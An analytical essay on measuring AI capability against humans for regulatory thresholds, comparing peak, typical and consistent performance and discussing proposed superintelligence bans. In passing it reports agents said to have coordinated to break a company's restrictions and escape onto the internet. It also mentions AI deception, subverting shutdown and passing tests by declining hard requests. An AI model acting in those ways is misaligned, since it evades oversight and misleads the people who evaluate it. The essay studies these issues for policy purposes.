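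A time limit constrains an AI less than it constrains a student, because a company can run many computers at once. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, points out that models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. She compares this to several students working separately and then handing in only their best answer. Human scores would probably rise too if students could do this.

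The comparison is apt, but it does not show that the model had several attempts. A system that chooses among its own drafts without outside help still gives one final answer, and students discard drafts too. They differ in how much work goes into the answer, so a fairer human opponent might be a team, or one student with a few extra days.

Mowshowitz considers parallel drafting fair because an AI can also do it in practical use. He adds that nearly all high-school students would score close to zero even with most of the help on Tao's list. That is a good reason to think the models were strong at mathematics, but it doesn't establish that they were better than the contestants, some of whom had perfect scores. The models and the best students were one problem apart, so details such as extra time could change which ranked higher.

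The number of attempts also matters in comparing ordinary public models on such a contest. Riehl writes that none of five models tested by MathArena, a project that runs AI systems on new competition problems, produced a completely correct solution to any of the 2025 problems. But Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much From the IMO* counts the best of four attempts and credits one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with solving a problem. Different ways of counting attempts may explain the conflict.

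Tao declined to comment on any company's own competition results unless the company had disclosed its method in advance. First Proof came closer to meeting that condition in its 2026 trial by setting the rules beforehand.

### Experts who know the job

METR's time horizons depend on which people it times. The professionals it hires have never seen the project. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the program.

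Familiarity with a piece of software can greatly reduce the time needed to work on it. When METR had outside contractors work on four problems in its own software, they took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fault took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81. If those ratios held for other work, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. An AI with a 12-hour horizon would then look much less impressive to an employer whose staff know the system well. Four problems are far too few to establish a general ratio, but they suggest that familiarity with a project can matter more than the differences between successive AI models.

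Skill also matters, and a METR researcher expects that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers.

The number of attempts also differs between AIs and humans. METR runs each AI six times on every task, but most tasks have only a few human attempts, and most of the longer ones have none. A few attempts may be enough to tell a ten-minute task from a ten-hour one, but they give little evidence of how reliably people succeed.

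### The task length at which people become more reliable

METR's horizons use fixed success rates of 50% and 80%, but people also fail more often at longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes measuring the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. It finds this length where METR's success curves for the AI and the testers cross.

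Let *h* be one side's 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of its curve. With *A* for the AI and *H* for the humans, the curves cross at the length *t* for which

log *t* = (*b*ᴬ log *h*ᴬ − *b*ᴴ log *h*ᴴ) / (*b*ᴬ − *b*ᴴ)

The testers' 50% horizon is 98 minutes, and GPT-5's is about 2.3 hours. The two curves cross at 4.5 hours, where each side succeeds about 36% of the time. Measured by the crossing point, GPT-5's horizon is almost twice what METR reports. The curves imply that GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and the testers 57%, while on 16-hour tasks the testers would complete about 22% and GPT-5 17%.

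The testers' estimated success rate falls to about 3% for month-long tasks. That figure seems to count every hour of the month, day and night. For the 167 working hours that METR counts as a month, the same curve gives about 7%. At either rate, METR's testers would apparently not complete half of all month-long tasks themselves, so the analysis has a good argument against waiting for AI to do so before calling it human-level.

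The crossing point is extremely sensitive when the two curves are almost equally steep, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had a steepness of 0.40, against 0.38 for the testers. An addendum to the analysis gives its crossing point as 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, with a caution against taking the figure literally. With the same rounded numbers, raising the model's steepness from 0.40 to 0.41 would lower the crossing point to about 500 years.

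Changing the assumption about people has an even greater effect. If the testers could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude Opus 4.5 would be more reliable than them only on tasks shorter than 35.9 minutes. Both calculations use the same AI results.

The testers could probably have done better. METR objects that they had little incentive to finish long tasks. They earned bonuses for finishing quickly, so they often gave up on tasks that looked long and moved on to ones that would pay sooner. Their failure rate therefore partly reflects how METR paid them. METR was mainly trying to collect successful attempts it could time, which is a sensible way to measure how long a task takes but a poor way to measure how often professionals fail.

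According to the analysis, even imperfect human data are a better standard than an arbitrary 50%. One commenter raised a deeper difficulty by asking what it would mean for a person to have a 50% chance of completing a year-long task. Somebody who hasn't finished after a year usually keeps working, so a human success rate depends heavily on how much time the tester allows.

The comparison is less close for newer models, at least against METR's actual testers. Applying the same method to METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 implies that the model would complete roughly 46% of 16-hour tasks, more than twice the testers' rate. It would be ahead of even the hypothetical stronger testers on tasks of up to about seven and a half hours. Both figures are rough, partly because METR had since enlarged its set of tasks.

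The analysis also forecast that AI would overtake people at every task length, in September 2026 for the measured testers and in April 2027 for people who complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. These dates come from a fitted curve that changes considerably depending on which models are included. Comparing success rates at each task length is better than using a fixed rate, but it needs testers who have a reason to finish.

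### Describing the human side

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares models with professionals on real work products. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in the occupation compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had made it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The human entry for each task was one professional's completed work, so the benchmark compared single products rather than the best that either side could do.

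A pairwise comparison measures typical quality well, but a win rate does not show how bad the losses are. A model could win 60% of its comparisons through neater presentation and lose the other 40% through errors that would get an employee fired.

Disagreement among the judges also makes the two sides look closer than they are. In *GDPval*, human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If one piece of work is always better and judges err independently, that rate implies that each judge is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was really better in 90% of cases would then win only about 76% of the comparisons. Quality is partly a matter of taste, so this is only a rough guide.

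Readers can judge comparisons like these only if the evaluator describes the human side as carefully as the AI side. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks AI developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers that used no human comparison to explain why. These requirements would be sensible in any field. Reports should also state how participants were paid, since METR's experience shows that pay can change the result.

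*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard as a whole. All three included several of the recommended details, but they included many inconsistently, and some details appeared in none of the reports.

The standard also has a gap for best-of-many results, because a developer has to justify its choice of human statistic only if it is neither the average nor the measure used for the AI. In the 100-task example, a developer could compare the AI's best-of-ten score of 76% with the expert's average of 60% without defending the choice. It would still have to report any differences between the two tests, so an attentive reader could discover that the AI had ten attempts and the expert had one.

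## Choosing the measure for a capability threshold

A developer needs to know in advance which test results would put its system over a legal threshold. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Suppose a company tests its model on a dangerous task twenty times, the model fails every time, and the company releases it. Whether that was reckless depends on how many attempts the law required.

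### The wording of proposed bans

Descriptions of the bill's central definition differ on whether matching human performance is enough. Sanders and Casar, in their summary, include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also writes "exceeds". The summary's wording would arguably ban a system that equals experts in 60 of 100 fields, beats them in 10 and trails them in 30, while the wording Stan describes would not.

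Whether a system beats experts in "most" fields also depends on how a regulator divides human thought into fields. If a system beats experts in 45 of 80 fields, it is ahead in most. If the regulator then splits five of the fields where it trails into three fields each, the system is ahead in 45 of 90, which is only half.

The summary applies to a system that "exhibits" such abilities, but it is unclear whether one success is enough to count as exhibiting them. Someone who once throws a basketball in from the halfway line hasn't shown much, because luck explains it. Neither has a model that picks the right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question at least once in ten attempts, since guessing would do that 94% of the time. But guessing practically never produces a long correct proof or a working attack on a secure program, so one success at such a task shows that the system has the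 ability. It doesn't show that anyone could afford to get the system to succeed again.

The summary also covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" these abilities, which favours counting the best of many attempts. A programmer can quickly write software that runs a model a hundred times and returns whichever answer passes a test, so the model's peak performance looks to the user like its typical performance. This works only where a good test exists, and "easily" still needs a limit in time, skill or money, the last of which would cap the number of attempts.

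The bill's second, broader ban forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason quotes the bill's definition of this term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

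Counting a single success makes little sense for deception. With a few thousand attempts, a tester could probably get at least one deceptive answer from any chatbot on the market, so a ban triggered by one success would cover them all. A better test would measure how often a system gives deceptive answers and how often people believe them. Weapons uplift needs a different test, because uplift means how much more people can do with the system than without it.

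Another listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the two verbs call for different measures. A laboratory can automate work only if the system is dependable enough to be left alone with it. But a system that fails nine times in ten can still accelerate research if staff can easily test its ideas. A regulator could also measure the pace of research directly, without counting how often the system succeeds. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI use in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "great" acceleration. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are developing now.

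The main definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, a criterion that involves no comparison with people. Nobody can test this by letting a system try, so a regulator would have to test the stages of such a plan separately and combine the results. Private retries can make an unlikely plan likely to succeed, so the regulator's assumption about retries could affect the combined result more than the test scores do.

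The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI avoids the problem of counting successes. Stan reports that the pause covers systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations, regardless of what they can do. A regulator can check this figure without testing the system, but it is a poor guide to peak performance. A model just below the threshold may solve more problems in a thousand attempts than a model above it solves in one, and the training figure doesn't include the computing power used for those attempts.

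### Does autonomy presuppose reliability?

Aguirre defines full artificial general intelligence as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three, and tiered regulation that requires extensive safety guarantees before anyone builds the most capable systems.

Of the three, autonomy is the most closely tied to reliability. If a person has to read a hundred answers and pick out the good one, the system isn't working independently. But an autonomous system can fail often if it notices its failures and tries again. A programmer who writes faulty code all morning, runs the tests and delivers a working program by evening has worked independently. So autonomy requires the whole process, including the system's own checks, to be reliable, even if individual attempts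 often fail.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, comes closer to requiring reliability. According to its text on congress.wiki, the bill would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI and give Congress evidence for future rules. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended settings. A system that succeeds only once in a thousand runs would not meet that description unless it could also find and use the successful run.

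A test for the combination of Aguirre's three properties has to look for all of them in the same runs. A regulator who tested them separately could find all three in a system that never combines them. For example, a model might solve a famous problem once in a hundred attempts, with a mathematician picking out the proof, and also manage a company's calendar alone for a month. The first result shows intelligence and the second autonomy, but neither shows that the model could carry out a difficult research programme alone.

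Aguirre also proposes hard caps on the computing power developers use to train and operate AI. Unlike the bill's 10²⁵ line, a cap on operation would limit how quickly anyone could make repeated attempts. It would be less effective against someone who is willing to wait or who spreads the attempts over many small computers.

### How evaluators count

In their published safety tests, AI companies have often counted a model's best result from several attempts. In its 2024 system card for the o1 model, OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 used the same rule with between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. In a March 2025 progress report, Anthropic counted the challenges that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved within five attempts.

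These rules make scores hard to compare and hide how reliably a model succeeds. A model with a 6% success rate will solve a challenge at least once in 12 attempts about half the time, and when it does, it gets the same credit as a model that never fails.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported raw counts instead. In April 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. From those counts, a reader can estimate that the model has a 30% chance of succeeding on a single attempt, a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 7% chance of succeeding twice in a row. A regulator who requires raw counts for each task can apply whichever measure the law specifies and switch to a new one later without repeating the tests.

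Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as a realistic misuser would. The code sets no number of attempts, but this principle implies a budget, because the number of attempts a misuser could make depends on how much they can spend.

### Peak performance within an attempt budget

Under this rule, a system crosses the threshold if an actor with a stated budget would have a stated chance of at least one success. The rule suits harms where the actor can recognise a rare success, reuse it, survive the failures and pay for the attempts.

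Suppose the budget is $1 million and each attempt costs $500, including the cost of checking the result. The actor can then make 2,000 attempts. If the system succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average (*p* = 0.1%), the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.865

or about 86%. A company that tested the same system with 100 attempts would see no success at all about 90% of the time. Even an honest test could therefore give the company no warning of a danger that an attacker with $1 million would probably find.

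The regulator must also choose the highest acceptable chance of at least one success within the budget of 2,000 attempts. If the limit is 50%, the threshold is a success probability of about 1 in 2,900 per attempt. If the limit is 5%, the threshold falls to about 1 in 39,000.

Falling prices can move a system across the line even if nobody changes it. The table keeps the budget at $1 million.

| Cost of one attempt | Attempts | Chance of a success, *p* = 0.1% | Chance of a success, *p* = 0.01% | *p* needed for an even chance |
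|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 200 | 18% | 2% | 1 in 290 |
| $500 | 2,000 | 86% | 18% | 1 in 2,900 |
| $50 | 20,000 | nearly 100% | 86% | 1 in 29,000 |
| $5 | 200,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1 in 290,000 |

Suppose a system is banned if it has at least an even chance of succeeding within the budget. A system with *p* = 0.01% is then legal at $500 per attempt and banned at $50. When *p* is small, cutting the price to a tenth has almost the same effect as making the system ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt. A regulator therefore has to review its decisions whenever prices fall, as well as when companies release new models.

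Cheaper computing has less effect when most of the money is spent on checking results. Suppose $100 of the $500 cost of an attempt pays for running the AI and $400 pays for a laboratory technician to test the result. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, an attempt still costs $410, and the budget buys about 2,400 attempts instead of 2,000. The chance that the system with *p* = 0.01% succeeds at least once rises only from 18% to 22%. A cheap new verifier could matter more than a cheaper model, so regulators should track both.

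Testing is the main practical difficulty. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 2,900 takes about 8,600 failures in a row, by the rule of three. At $500 per attempt, that would cost $4.3 million, over four times what the attacker would spend. A tester can get useful evidence for less money by measuring the stages of a task separately, using the methods for forecasting rare outcomes from small samples, or testing many similar tasks. If a system has a 0.1% chance of success at each of 50 dangerous tasks, 100 attempts at every task will produce at least one success 99% of the time. That would reveal the danger, though it would not give a reliable success rate for any one task.

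The same difficulty would arise when a company tries to make a model safe again. The department proposed in the bill would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Even a long run of failures cannot show that a capability is gone, because a single later success would show that it remains.

Critics could object that almost anything looks capable given enough attempts. A program that tries every code will open any four-digit lock within 10,000 attempts, but nobody would call it superhuman. One reply is to compare the AI with other ways of spending the same money. If $1 million spent on experts or ordinary search software gives the same chance of success as $1 million spent on the AI, the AI has added little. This comparison works well for a law about exceeding human experts but less well for a law about danger, because many experts would refuse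 to help a criminal, who may still be able to use a model that anyone can download.

The choice of budget is also disputable. A criminal group may have $1 million, but a government could spend $1 billion, which buys two million attempts at $500 each. A threshold set for governments would restrict far more systems, and it might achieve little because a government that rich can often build its own AI. The budget should probably match the actors the law can stop. Even then, the law has to account for several such actors. A system with *p* = 0.02% gives one group with $1 million a 33% chance of success, so it would be legal under an even-chance rule. Five such groups together would have an 86% chance.

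AI systems can cause harm by accident, without an attacker. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident in July in which over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. For harms of this kind, each use of the system counts as an attempt. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting something disastrous on any task and handles a million tasks a day, the chance that it does so at least once on a given day is 63%.

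A developer could game the rule by raising its price. At $5,000 per attempt, the budget buys only 200 attempts, so the regulator should use the cost of running the model instead of the listed price. The developer could also game the rule by testing the model with poor software or an expensive verifier. Limits on how often a customer can retry, however, may reduce the danger. If a company reliably cuts off anyone who makes ten suspicious attempts, attackers get fewer attempts, unless they can open new accounts or obtain a copy of the model.

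### Typical performance

A rule based on single attempts compares an AI's average success rate with an expert's. It is easy to explain and needs fewer runs than the other measures. It also reflects what most people get from a system, because they ask once and use the answer. It is the right measure for a harm that allows only one try, such as a fraudulent phone call to a suspicious bank clerk.

A rule based on typical performance would allow a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, because the average expert does far better. It may also restrict systems that are useful and fairly harmless. For example, a bookkeeping assistant that gets more accounts right than a professional would exceed the threshold, but there would be little reason to ban it. Broad bans that count "most domains or tasks" may also restrict harmless systems, because most human tasks are harmless.

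Supporters could reply that a regulator can set a lower bar. The law could apply once 1% of single attempts at writing a cyberattack succeed, rather than only once the AI matches experts. This is a good reply, and it shows that the first two rules are closer than they seem. For a single task, a rule that allows 2,000 attempts and requires an even chance of at least one success is the same as a single-attempt rule with a bar of about 0.035%, so the disagreement is only about how low the bar should be.

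The two rules differ for a set of tasks, because an average success rate of 1% could mean that an AI succeeds reliably at one weapon task in a hundred or that it has a small chance of succeeding at each. A law on dangerous tasks should therefore apply the threshold to each task separately.

A developer could lower its model's average score without making the model much less useful to a determined user. If the developer sets the model to think only briefly by default, single-attempt success might fall from 60% to 30%, but a user could get back to 66% by trying three times. The developer could also fill the benchmark with tasks that the model always fails. To prevent this, the regulator has to choose the tasks and test the model at its best settings.

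### Consistent or worst-case performance

People who fear mainly that AI might replace human workers or act without supervision have a reason to prefer a threshold that requires reliable performance. Few employers would hand a whole department to a system that fails one time in ten, and an AI that makes obvious mistakes is unlikely to take over a government.

However, a consistency rule for banning dangerous systems would permit any system that needs several private attempts to do serious damage. It would also restrict systems for being reliable rather than for being dangerous. Suppose one company makes a predictable office assistant that handles a broad range of tasks better than people do, while a rival makes an erratic system that is wrong half the time but often finds serious flaws in software. The rule would restrict only the office assistant, and it would give the rival a reason to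 keep its system erratic.

The million-move puzzle solution showed that a dependable process can have undependable parts. This weakens an argument that advocates of the reliability rule could make, that erratic systems are not a threat because serious plans require many successes in a row. A fair consistency test would therefore have to cover the whole process, including every check and repeated attempt a user could add. With such a test, the reliability rule gives results much closer to those of the peak rule.

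A worst-case standard would almost never restrict anything, because a determined opponent could presumably find a weakness in any general system, as happened with the Go programs.

Demanding standards make more sense when a company asks for permission. According to Roll Call, the bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The government could use peak performance to decide which systems to restrict and consistency to decide which may run without supervision. A system could then be capable enough to need approval but too unreliable to get it. A company would gain nothing by making its system erratic, because an erratic system would not be approved.

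Companies could game an approval test too, mainly by choosing easy cases. An agent might pass by declining every difficult request. That may be acceptable if the agent also declines such requests in use and a person handles them, so the regulator should record how often it declines.

### A different measure for each route to harm

Under the last rule, the regulator starts with how a particular harm would happen. It asks how many tries the actor gets, who can recognise a success and what happens after a failure, then chooses the measure based on the answers.

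| Route to harm | What the actor needs | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a software flaw on a private copy | One success that a test can confirm | Peak performance within a budget |
| Breaking into a live, monitored network | Success before a failure raises the alarm | Typical performance on the first live attempt |
| Guiding a beginner through dangerous laboratory work | Good advice at many steps, with slow and costly failures | Typical performance over the whole project, compared with beginners who have no AI |
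| Speeding up AI research | Some good ideas and a cheap way to test them | The pace of research, or peak performance within a budget |
| Running essential services without supervision | Very few serious failures, even under attack | Consistent and worst-case performance, as a condition of approval |

This rule avoids the worst mistakes of the other three. It would flag the system that finds software flaws once in a thousand attempts, but not the dependable bookkeeping assistant.

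The rule covers only the routes to harm that someone has thought to put in the table, so the regulator would clear a system that is dangerous in some other way. A sensible default is to apply the peak rule to any new danger until there is evidence that actors cannot retry or cannot recognise a success. This errs toward restriction, but a company can challenge the default by providing that evidence.

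Using many tests also produces more false alarms. If a regulator tests 20 routes, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a danger, a harmless system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Repeating any failed test on fresh tasks would remove most of these errors. Letting a company repeat the tests until it passes them all would be unsafe, because the company could then choose its best result from many attempts.

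A developer could game this rule by arguing for the most lenient measure. It might claim that attackers could not check the AI's answers, or that a failed attempt would always expose the attacker. Outsiders can test these claims. For example, a regulator could pay security researchers to see whether they can retry without detection. The regulator should check again when circumstances change, because a new testing tool can allow thousands of attempts at a task that once needed expert review.

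A legislature that wants to ban AI for exceeding people in general still needs a way to measure that. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the United Kingdom has the same aim as the American one. Such a law could let each field supply its own measure. Mathematicians could compare the best results that people and AI produce for the same money, while surgeons could compare how often operations go wrong. The regulator would then count the fields in which the AI is ahead. This is fairer than applying one measure everywhere, because it judges the AI by what makes someone good at the job. But as the 100-task example showed, the lead can change with the number of attempts even when neither side's abilities do, so the regulator would have to publish each field's measure and budget before testing begins.
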